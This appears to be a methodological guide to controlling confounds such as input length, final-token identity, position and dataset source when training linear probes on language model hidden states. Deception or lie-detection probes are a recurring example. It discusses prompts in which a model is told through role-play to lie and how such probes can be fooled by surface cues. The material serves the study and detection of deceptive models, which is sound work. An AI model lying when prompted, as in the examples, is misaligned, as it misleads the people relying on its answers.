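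Truncating texts to a common length keeps more examples than selecting texts whose lengths already match. In a decoder, keeping only the first 20 tokens is the same as reading the full text at its 20th token, so later tokens cannot affect the activation being probed. The 20th token also varies between texts, and its identity can still predict the label unless the researcher adds a fixed suffix after the cut. Keeping the last 20 tokens preserves the ending but removes earlier context that the model may need to represent the concept.

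### Filler text

Adding text to the shorter inputs avoids discarding data, but the added text can itself become a cue. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) tested whether length explained a difference between lies and honest answers. The role-play instructions used to produce lies were longer than the plain questions used for honest answers, so Nyoma prepended repeated "Note:" tokens to the honest prompts until the lengths matched.

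The test did not involve a trained probe. It measured residual rank, which describes how widely the hidden states of a prompt spread over different directions. If a matrix contains these states and has singular values σ_1, σ_2 and so on, from largest to smallest, then

residual rank = 1 − (σ_1 + … + σ_8) / (sum of all σ_i)

Residual rank is high when the eight main directions capture little of the matrix. For 20 geographical facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, it separated lies from honest answers with an AUC of 1.000 before and after the filler. The average residual rank for honest answers rose from 0.160 to 0.179, and the ratio of the average for lies to the average for honest answers fell from 1.489 to 1.326.

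The test is too weak to support Nyoma's conclusion that length is not a confound. The filler closed about a quarter of the gap between the averages, but the AUC was already perfect and could not reflect this. Repeating the same token probably also adds similar hidden states, which would raise residual rank less than varied text of the same length. Role-play instructions are varied text, so their length may account for more of the gap than the filler closed.

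If someone trained a last-token probe on these prompts, it could separate the classes perfectly just by detecting the filler. Only the honest prompts contain "Note:", and attention can carry that information to the last token.

A better design puts filler in both classes. For every prompt, regardless of its class, the researcher draws a number between 0 and R at random and prepends that many tokens of varied, neutral text. Neither the presence of filler nor its amount then predicts the label. Suppose that each lie prompt was originally g tokens longer than each honest one. The AUROC of total length falls from 1 to approximately

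1 − ½(1 − g/R)²

For a difference of 18 tokens and up to 200 tokens of filler, this is 0.59. The original difference remains, however, and a probe that could read both the total length and the amount of filler could recover it by subtracting the filler from the total.

Reducing the difference in length before adding filler is therefore better. In Nyoma's experiment, the honest prompts could have included a role-play instruction to answer truthfully, about as long as the instruction to lie. This would also have prevented a probe from detecting role-play instead of lying. If the remaining difference were three tokens, adding up to 60 tokens of filler would reduce the AUROC of length to 0.55.

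### Random prefixes and aligned positions

Adding the same number of tokens to every input does not control for length, as an early test with a prefix shows. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained probes on hidden states in Llama-2 models to predict the locations of places and the dates of people and events. In one test they put ten random tokens before each name, drawn separately for each name. This reduced the probes' R² more than they expected.

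The prefix moved every name by ten positions, so names with more tokens still ended later. Position alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drop. The random tokens differed between names, and attention could carry information about them to the read token as noise. A prefix shared by all inputs would avoid this noise, but it would also leave the differences in length.

Gurnee and Tegmark usually probed the last token of the name, so their probes had access to that token's identity. For news headlines, they also tried adding a full stop to the end and probing there, which gave every headline the same one-token suffix. Garg later compared their results with predictions from short character sequences in the names. For places in New York City, where the probes did worst, the published scores could be explained by either a representation of the city's layout or cues in the names.

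Aligning positions goes further, by fixing both the total length and the place where the important words occur. The simplest way is to build pairs that differ in one word, with a common beginning and ending. This example assumes that each word is a single token:

```
position    0     1     2      3    4       5    6    7        8    9        10

true        BOS   The   city   of   Paris   is   in   France   .    Answer   :
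false       BOS   The   city   of   Rome    is   in   France   .    Answer   :
```

The cities are at the same position in both inputs, and a probe at the colon reads the same token at the same position in each. All inputs have equal length, so they need no padding. Attention can still carry information about the city to the colon, so each city and each country should appear equally often in true and false statements.

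A two-token name and a four-token name can be aligned at their first tokens or their last tokens, but not both. Filler can equalise the total input length, but the number of tokens in the name remains a possible cue. Using only names with the same token count removes this cue but makes the dataset smaller.

*RoutePrism* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design to study memory in AI agents. The four prompts for each question had the same answer options, number of records and total token length, and differed in only one record. In one set of 33 questions, the model was about 88% accurate when that record supported the correct answer and 28% accurate when another record replaced it. Length cannot explain this difference. The study compared the model's answers, but the same prompts would suit a probe.

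They matched the lengths using one of OpenAI's tokenizers, but one of their five models was Qwen3-8B, which has its own tokenizer. Prompts with equal token counts under one tokenizer may have different counts under another, so a researcher who probes several models needs to check the alignment for each.

The table compares the controls for a last-token probe on a decoder. None of them prevents earlier words from affecting the probed token through attention.

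| Control | Read-token identity | Read position and length | Padding errors | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed suffix | Removed | Not removed | Not removed, but a wrong read token is easy to notice | May change what the model computes |
| Exact length pairs | Not removed | Removed | Balanced if each pair shares a batch | Can discard most of the data |
| Histogram matching | Not removed | Reduced, depending on the bins | Reduced if the classes share batches | Leaves differences within bins |
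| Items of equal token count in one template | Removed only if the template adds a suffix | Removed | No padding needed | Less representative items |
| Truncation to a fixed length | Not removed without a suffix | Removed | No padding needed | Loses part of the text |
| Random filler in both classes | Not removed | Reduced | Reduced if the classes share batches | Longer and noisier inputs |
| Aligned positions with a common suffix | Removed | Removed | No padding needed | Narrow, artificial dataset |

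## Controls applied in the analysis: baselines, control labels and regression

Researchers using an existing dataset often cannot change the inputs, but they can still test for confounds during the analysis. They can probe a layer where the concept cannot yet be present, train probes on arbitrary labels, compare the probe with a predictor that uses only the confound, or subtract the confound's effect from the hidden states. Some of these tests can have only one outcome, whatever the model represents, so it helps to work out which outcomes were possible before interpreting a result.

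### The layer-0 check

The easiest test is to train the probe at layer 0. In a RoPE model, if all inputs end with the same suffix, the layer-0 state at the final token is that token's embedding, which is the same for every input. The probe therefore gives all inputs the same score, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. An AUROC above 0.5 means the extraction is faulty. For example, the code may be reading padding tokens in the shorter inputs, or its "layer 0" may be the output of the first layer. Rounding cannot be the cause, because looking up an embedding gives the same numbers in every batch.

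In GPT-2, the state at layer 0 also contains a position vector, so if every input ends in the same token, a layer-0 probe at that token is a baseline for length alone. This baseline is more flexible than a logistic regression on the token count, because it can give different positions almost unrelated scores, whereas the regression's scores can only rise or fall steadily with length. If the final token varies, the layer-0 probe shows how well token identity and position together predict the label.

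Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, applied the check to Gemma 3 1B. The probes read an average over all tokens, so at layer 0 they had every word but not word order. The first task was to tell positive adjectives from negative ones in fixed templates. The probe scored 100% at layer 0, although none of the adjectives in the test prompts had appeared in training. Words such as "glorious" and "wonderful" have similar embeddings, so the probe did not need anything the model computes from context.

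In the second task, half of the adjectives were negated, so "not terrible" counted as positive and "not wonderful" as negative. No probe that adds up a score for each word can get all four combinations right. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" together contain the same words as "terrible" and "not wonderful", so both pairs get the same total score, but the probe would need to score the positive pair higher. Accuracy was 50% at layer 0, 73% at layer 4 and 100% by layer 8, so the model must have combined the words in those layers.

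Probe accuracy that rises from chance across layers can still be due to a confound. After the first attention layer, the final token's state can also reflect earlier words and the length of the input. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, a probe for types of reasoning was close to chance in the early layers of Qwen3-14B and reached 100% at layer 32 of 40. Each type of reasoning came from a different dataset, so the rise could reflect the model's growing ability to distinguish the datasets.

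### Random labels for each word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising words. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags. The word then kept that tag in every sentence. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag, and it can do no better than chance on words that were not in the training data. They defined

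selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives their results for ELMo as percentages. The untrained version kept ELMo's trained word vectors but passed them through layers with random weights.

| Probe | Hidden states | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
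| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The non-linear probe was barely more accurate than the linear one on the real task but much better at memorising arbitrary tags, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Layer 2 and the untrained layers gave almost the same accuracy on the real task, but words were harder to identify from layer 2. Hewitt and Liang therefore concluded that the layer 2 probe relied less on word identity and more on what ELMo had learned.

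*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that the control task is too simple to resemble language, because a lookup table with no trained parameters solves it as well as anything can. That simplicity is useful when the concern is token identity, because the shortcut to be ruled out is itself a lookup table from tokens to labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring instead the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. Memorising a tag for every word makes the message longer, even if the final accuracy is high.

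The control task is less useful for a probe that reads only final tokens. If the texts end in just four different tokens, almost any probe can learn an arbitrary label for each, so selectivity will be low or negative even for a good deception probe. If they all end in the same token, there is nothing to memorise. Low selectivity shows that the probe could have memorised tokens, but it doesn't show that the probe did so on the real task.

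Some researchers use a looser control, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes as assigning random labels to inputs. If each input gets its own random label, no probe can beat chance on new inputs on average, so selectivity is just accuracy minus chance. A deception probe that only detects length would have high selectivity, so this does not show that the representation encodes the intended property, although the survey treats high selectivity as a sign of this. Leung's sentiment probe was highly selective even though the answer was already in the embeddings.

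A single random assignment of control labels can also be misleading. The highest selectivity in Leung's first task was 0.73. Because accuracy cannot exceed 1, the control probe must have scored 0.27 or less, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. Averaging over many random assignments would give a more reliable baseline, as Noël did with scrambled directions.

### Random labels for each position

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapted the control task to position. They had a model reason step by step, then copied the hidden state at each token of its reasoning into a second run, where the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled each state by whether the second run gave the right answer, and used a probe to predict this label from the state.

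States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well just by estimating position. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested for this with two sets of control labels. In the first, all states at a given position got the same random label. In the second, they shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, so every position kept its success rate but the labels no longer matched the individual states. The table gives the average AUROC over 25 tasks.

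| Model | Real labels | One random label per position | Labels shuffled within each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The second control is closer to the confound. Random labels can change at every token, so a probe needs the exact position to learn them, but it needs only a rough estimate of position to learn a general decline in success. The scores of 0.552 and 0.532 indicate how much a linear probe gained from the real trend. They are far below the scores with real labels, so position explains little of the probes' performance.

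Other confounds could still explain part of the probe's accuracy. Shuffling labels within a position moves them between questions and between tokens, so it doesn't control for question difficulty or token identity. If most states from easy questions succeed, a probe can gain accuracy by recognising those questions. It can also gain accuracy by recognising tokens if, for example, states at digits succeed more often than states at commas. Comparing states within one question would control for difficulty, and shuffling labels among states with the same token would control for token identity.

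The shuffled control also works for a last-token probe when researchers cannot match lengths. Suppose a dataset contains these 20 texts:

| Length | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens | 8 | 2 |
| 20 tokens | 2 | 8 |

Token count alone has an AUROC of 0.80. Shuffling the labels separately within the ten longer texts and the ten shorter texts leaves the counts in the table unchanged, so token count still scores 0.80. A probe that detects only length does equally well on the real and shuffled labels. If a probe scores 0.95 on the real labels and 0.80 on the shuffled ones, it has detected a difference between texts of the same length. With real data, each length needs enough texts of both classes for the shuffling to change anything.

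### Matching several token properties

Tokens differ in frequency, length, capitalisation and other ways that can correlate with a label. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, controlled for several such properties at once. They probed the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary item and converts the final hidden state into a score for each possible next token. Their probes tried to recognise the rows of words in 35 categories, such as nouns for animals. Three controls tested whether superficial properties could explain the results:

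- a probe that saw only the token's frequency, character length, type, leading space and the size of its row
- categories made of random tokens matched to the real ones on these properties
- real labels shuffled among tokens with similar properties

In Pythia-160M, median accuracy across the categories rose from 50% before training to 87% at the end. After 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, all 35 categories scored above the 95th percentile of both the random categories and the shuffled labels. He and colleagues ran only 20 random versions of each control per category. Even a real category that scores above all 20 has a p-value of 1/21 (0.048), so the evidence for any single category is modest.

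The controls did not account for variants of the same word. Forms such as "dog" and "Dog" are separate tokens, and 37% of the category tokens in the test data had a variant in the training data. When He and colleagues kept all variants of a word on the same side of the split, final median accuracy fell to 84%. Accuracy for one category, which had 24 tokens from only 14 words, fell to 50% throughout training. A last-token probe can have the same problem if, for example, the training data contains statements ending in "Paris" and the test data contains statements ending in "PARIS".

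These results concern rows of a weight matrix, which do not depend on context. For hidden states, a comparable control would shuffle labels among inputs with the same type of final token and a similar length.

### Baselines that see only the confound

A confound-only baseline is most informative alongside an estimate of the best possible score. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) provide both in *How Much is Left?*. Their probe predicted the length of a model's response from the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. Longer prompts may lead to longer responses, so they also trained ridge regressions (linear regressions with a penalty on large weights) on surface features of the prompt. The table gives the average error for Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems.

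| Predictor | Average error, in tokens |
|---|---|
| Same number every time (the median) | 58.7 |
| Prompt length | 52.4 |
| TF-IDF word counts | 52.0 |
| Prompt length and word counts | 50.5 |
| Probe | 42.3 |

Compared with the constant, the surface features reduced the error by 8.2 tokens and the probe by 16.4. Even a perfect probe would make some errors, because the model samples its words at random and its responses to the same prompt can vary in length. Merzouk and colleagues generated ten responses to each prompt and found that this variation alone produces an error of about 35 tokens. The probe achieved 69% of the possible improvement over the constant, and the surface features 34%.

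The probe might have used different, more predictive information, so half of what it detected was not necessarily surface information. A single regression on both the surface features and the probe's prediction would show how much the probe adds beyond the surface features.

Merzouk and colleagues also trained a probe to predict, at every token of the response, how many tokens remained. Position is a confound because later tokens usually have fewer tokens after them. Their baseline started from the length predicted at the end of the prompt and subtracted one for each token written. Its average error was 44.0 tokens, compared with 36.6 for the probe. Across all models and datasets, the probe beat the baseline by more than one token in 13 of 20 cases.

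Probes trained on shuffled targets did far worse than the real probe. This is weaker evidence, because shuffling also broke the link between position and the number of remaining tokens, so a probe that detected only position would also have outperformed the shuffled-target probes.

One of Merzouk and colleagues' findings may depend on token identity. When Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait", usually to correct itself, the predicted number of remaining tokens rose by 73 on average. At other tokens at similar positions, it fell by about 1. The model may represent the extra work ahead, but, as they acknowledge, the probe may simply have learned to predict a high number at "Wait" because the word tends to come before long continuations in the training data. A better test would compare occurrences of "Wait" with each other, to see whether the prediction is higher when the remaining text is longer.

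### Correlation after accounting for length

When the target is a number, partial correlation measures how well a probe predicts it beyond what length explains. Let x be the probe's prediction, y the target and z the token count. With r for the correlation between two of them,

r_xy given z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

If the prediction is just length plus unrelated noise, r_xy equals r_xz r_yz and the partial correlation is zero.

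In *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, token count predicted the number of propositions in a sentence better than two of the three probes did. After the study controlled for length, the probes' partial correlations with the number of propositions were still 0.40 to 0.49, while the rule-based counter's was −0.18.

To see how a high correlation shrinks, take the best probe, which had a correlation of 0.827 with the number of propositions, compared with 0.81 for token count. Suppose that the probe's predictions have a correlation of 0.82 with token count. The formula gives

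(0.827 − 0.82 × 0.81) / √((1 − 0.82²)(1 − 0.81²)) ≈ 0.49

Partial correlation removes only the linear effect of length. The study's pairs of sentences with equal token counts rule out any effect of length. The probes ranked 67% to 71% of these pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

Controlling for a confound does not prevent information from leaking from the test data. A pilot for the same study controlled for length but still produced wrong conclusions because of such a leak. With 48 sentences, a modern embedding model had a partial correlation of 0.58 and a 2021 model only 0.14, but in the full study the 2021 model had the highest partial correlation of the three models. The pilot had used the test sentences to rescale the embeddings, and with far fewer sentences than dimensions, this let the regression almost reproduce the labels it was supposed to predict.

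### Regressing out a confound

Researchers can also remove a confound from the hidden states before training the probe. They fit a regression that predicts each entry of the state from the confound, subtract the prediction, and probe the remainder, called the residual.

The drawback is that this also removes part of the concept when the two are correlated. Let c be +1 for deceptive texts and −1 for honest ones, let z be length, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that the classes are equally common. Along one direction, let the state be

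h = a·c + b·z + noise

If r is the correlation between c and z, regressing h on z gives a slope of b + a·r. The residual is

h − (b + a·r)·z = a·(c − r·z) + noise

The term b·z has gone, as intended. But the average length in each class is r·c, so the gap between the class averages shrinks from the 2a that deception alone would produce to

2a(1 − r²)

The share of the gap due to deception that remains is 75% at r = 0.5, 19% at r = 0.9 and zero at r = 1. A regression that includes both c and z estimates b separately from the effect of c, so subtracting only b·z preserves the whole gap. The estimate of b becomes unreliable as r approaches 1, and is impossible to obtain at r = 1.

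### When the confound is the label

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* used 250 questions from each of three datasets: LogiQA for deductive reasoning, ARC for inductive reasoning and αNLI for abductive reasoning (choosing the best explanation). A linear probe at the last token of the prompt identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. The study then used ridge regression to remove the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response from the hidden states. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. The paper concludes that differences in format explain the separation entirely.

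This conclusion does not follow, because each type of reasoning came from one dataset, so the source label and the class label are the same variable. An ordinary regression on the source predicts each state by the average for its source, which leaves the residual

r_i = h_i − (mean state of the source of input i)

Within each class, the residuals therefore average to zero. With two classes and labels y_i of 0 or 1, a logistic regression that starts from w = 0 would first move in the direction

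Σ_i (y_i − ȳ) r_i

where ȳ is the average label. This sum is zero because the residuals in each class add up to zero. Logistic regression has no local minima to get stuck in, so w = 0 is already the best solution and the probe learns nothing. The same holds for three classes, and also if the regression includes other features. Ridge regression can leave a trace of the class means, so the result is approximate in practice.

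Four invented hidden states, each a single number, show that the cause of the difference does not matter:

| Source | State | Residual | Class, if each source has one class | Class, if each source has both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | +1 | Deductive | Deductive |
| 1 | 4 | −1 | Deductive | Inductive |
| 2 | 2 | +1 | Inductive | Deductive |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | Inductive | Inductive |

In the fourth column, each class has one residual of +1 and one of −1, so the probe performs at chance. It would do so even if the original number measured only the type of reasoning, so the fall from 100% accuracy to chance is not evidence about format. The 100% accuracy is not evidence of distinct types of reasoning either, because the probe may have learned to recognise the datasets.

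Another problem is that removing response length may remove part of the concept being probed. The model writes its response after the token that the probe reads, and some types of reasoning may need longer answers, so length may be a consequence of the concept.

The paper also reports that the number of answer options alone predicts the type of reasoning with 33.3% accuracy, but the figure should be about 66.7%. Only αNLI has two options, so all 250 of its questions can be identified. LogiQA and ARC both have four, so guessing one of them for the other 500 questions gets 250 right, for a total of 500 out of 750. Always guessing the same type would give 33.3%, which suggests a fault in the baseline.

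The paper's other results are more informative. The probe remained nearly perfect on LogiQA and ARC alone, so it did not need to use the number of options. The researchers also pushed the hidden states from one class average toward another while the model was answering. Five of 20 random directions did at least as well as the targeted ones. This is weak evidence that the model does not use the difference between the class averages, but it does not show what the probe detected.

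A better study would include several sources for each type of reasoning. Researchers could then train the probe on some sources and test it on others, so that a quirk of one dataset would no longer help. Regressing out the source would still remove the class, because each source would still contain only one class. Sources that each contain several types of reasoning would be even better, because the difference between classes would remain after the regression. In the last column of the table, where each source contains both classes, subtracting the source average leaves every deductive state at +1 and every inductive state at −1.

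### Checking what remains

After removing a confound, researchers should check whether a new probe can still detect it. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested the common shortcut of training a probe and deleting only the direction it found. In small models trained on tasks such as tracking nested brackets, a new probe usually recovered the original accuracy, in one case scoring 98.8% after the deletion compared with 98.7% before. The information was also present along other directions, so a probe for deception could still use a confound removed this way.

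Iterative nullspace projection and regression on length are both more thorough than deleting one direction. The first trains a probe, deletes its direction, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. The second regresses every entry of the state on length, which removes the linear relationship with length from all directions at once. A new linear regression on the same data will then fail to predict length by construction. A more useful check is to train a probe to distinguish medium-length inputs from very short and very long ones, because a linear function of length cannot separate these groups.

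### Untrained models and shuffled weights

Another baseline is to probe a model with its initial random weights, or to shuffle the values within each of the trained model's weight matrices, which destroys their learned arrangement, and probe the result. Both models still receive the same tokens and apply the same causal mask, so their hidden states can still carry token identity and position. If a probe does as well on either of them as on the trained model, its score is not evidence of anything the trained model learned.

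The baseline can be high even for an untrained model. He and colleagues tested Pythia-6.9B on sentences in which one person gives something to another. A probe on the untrained model identified with 92.8% accuracy whether the recipient was the first or second person named, so most of the final accuracy on that task is not evidence of learning. On a task about singular and plural subjects, by contrast, the probe started near chance and was almost perfect after 512 steps of training the model.

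Training can make confounds easier for a probe to read, so a lower score on a shuffled model does not prove that the trained model represents the concept. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on control tasks like Hewitt and Liang's dropped substantially when the model had random weights. In Hewitt and Liang's ELMo experiments, control accuracy was instead highest on the untrained layers. Their baseline kept the trained word vectors, which may explain the difference, so researchers should report whether they randomised the embeddings too.

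Probes on shuffled models sometimes score well below the 50% expected on balanced data from a model without useful information. The way the data are split can cause this. Suppose a dataset has ten statements about Peru, five true and five false, and two chosen at random go into the test set. If both are false, the training set has five true statements and three false ones. A probe that can recognise only the word "Peru" learns to answer "true" and gets both test statements wrong. The same happens in reverse if both are true. If there is one of each, the training set is balanced and the probe can only guess.

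The chance that both test statements have the same label is 4/9, so the expected accuracy is

4/9 × 0 + 5/9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.28

With 100 statements about Peru, 20 of them in the test set, the probe's accuracy would be about 0.42. A trained model can show the same effect if the probe has no better cue than the country. Keeping all statements about a country on the same side of the split prevents this effect, because the probe has learned nothing about the countries in the test set.
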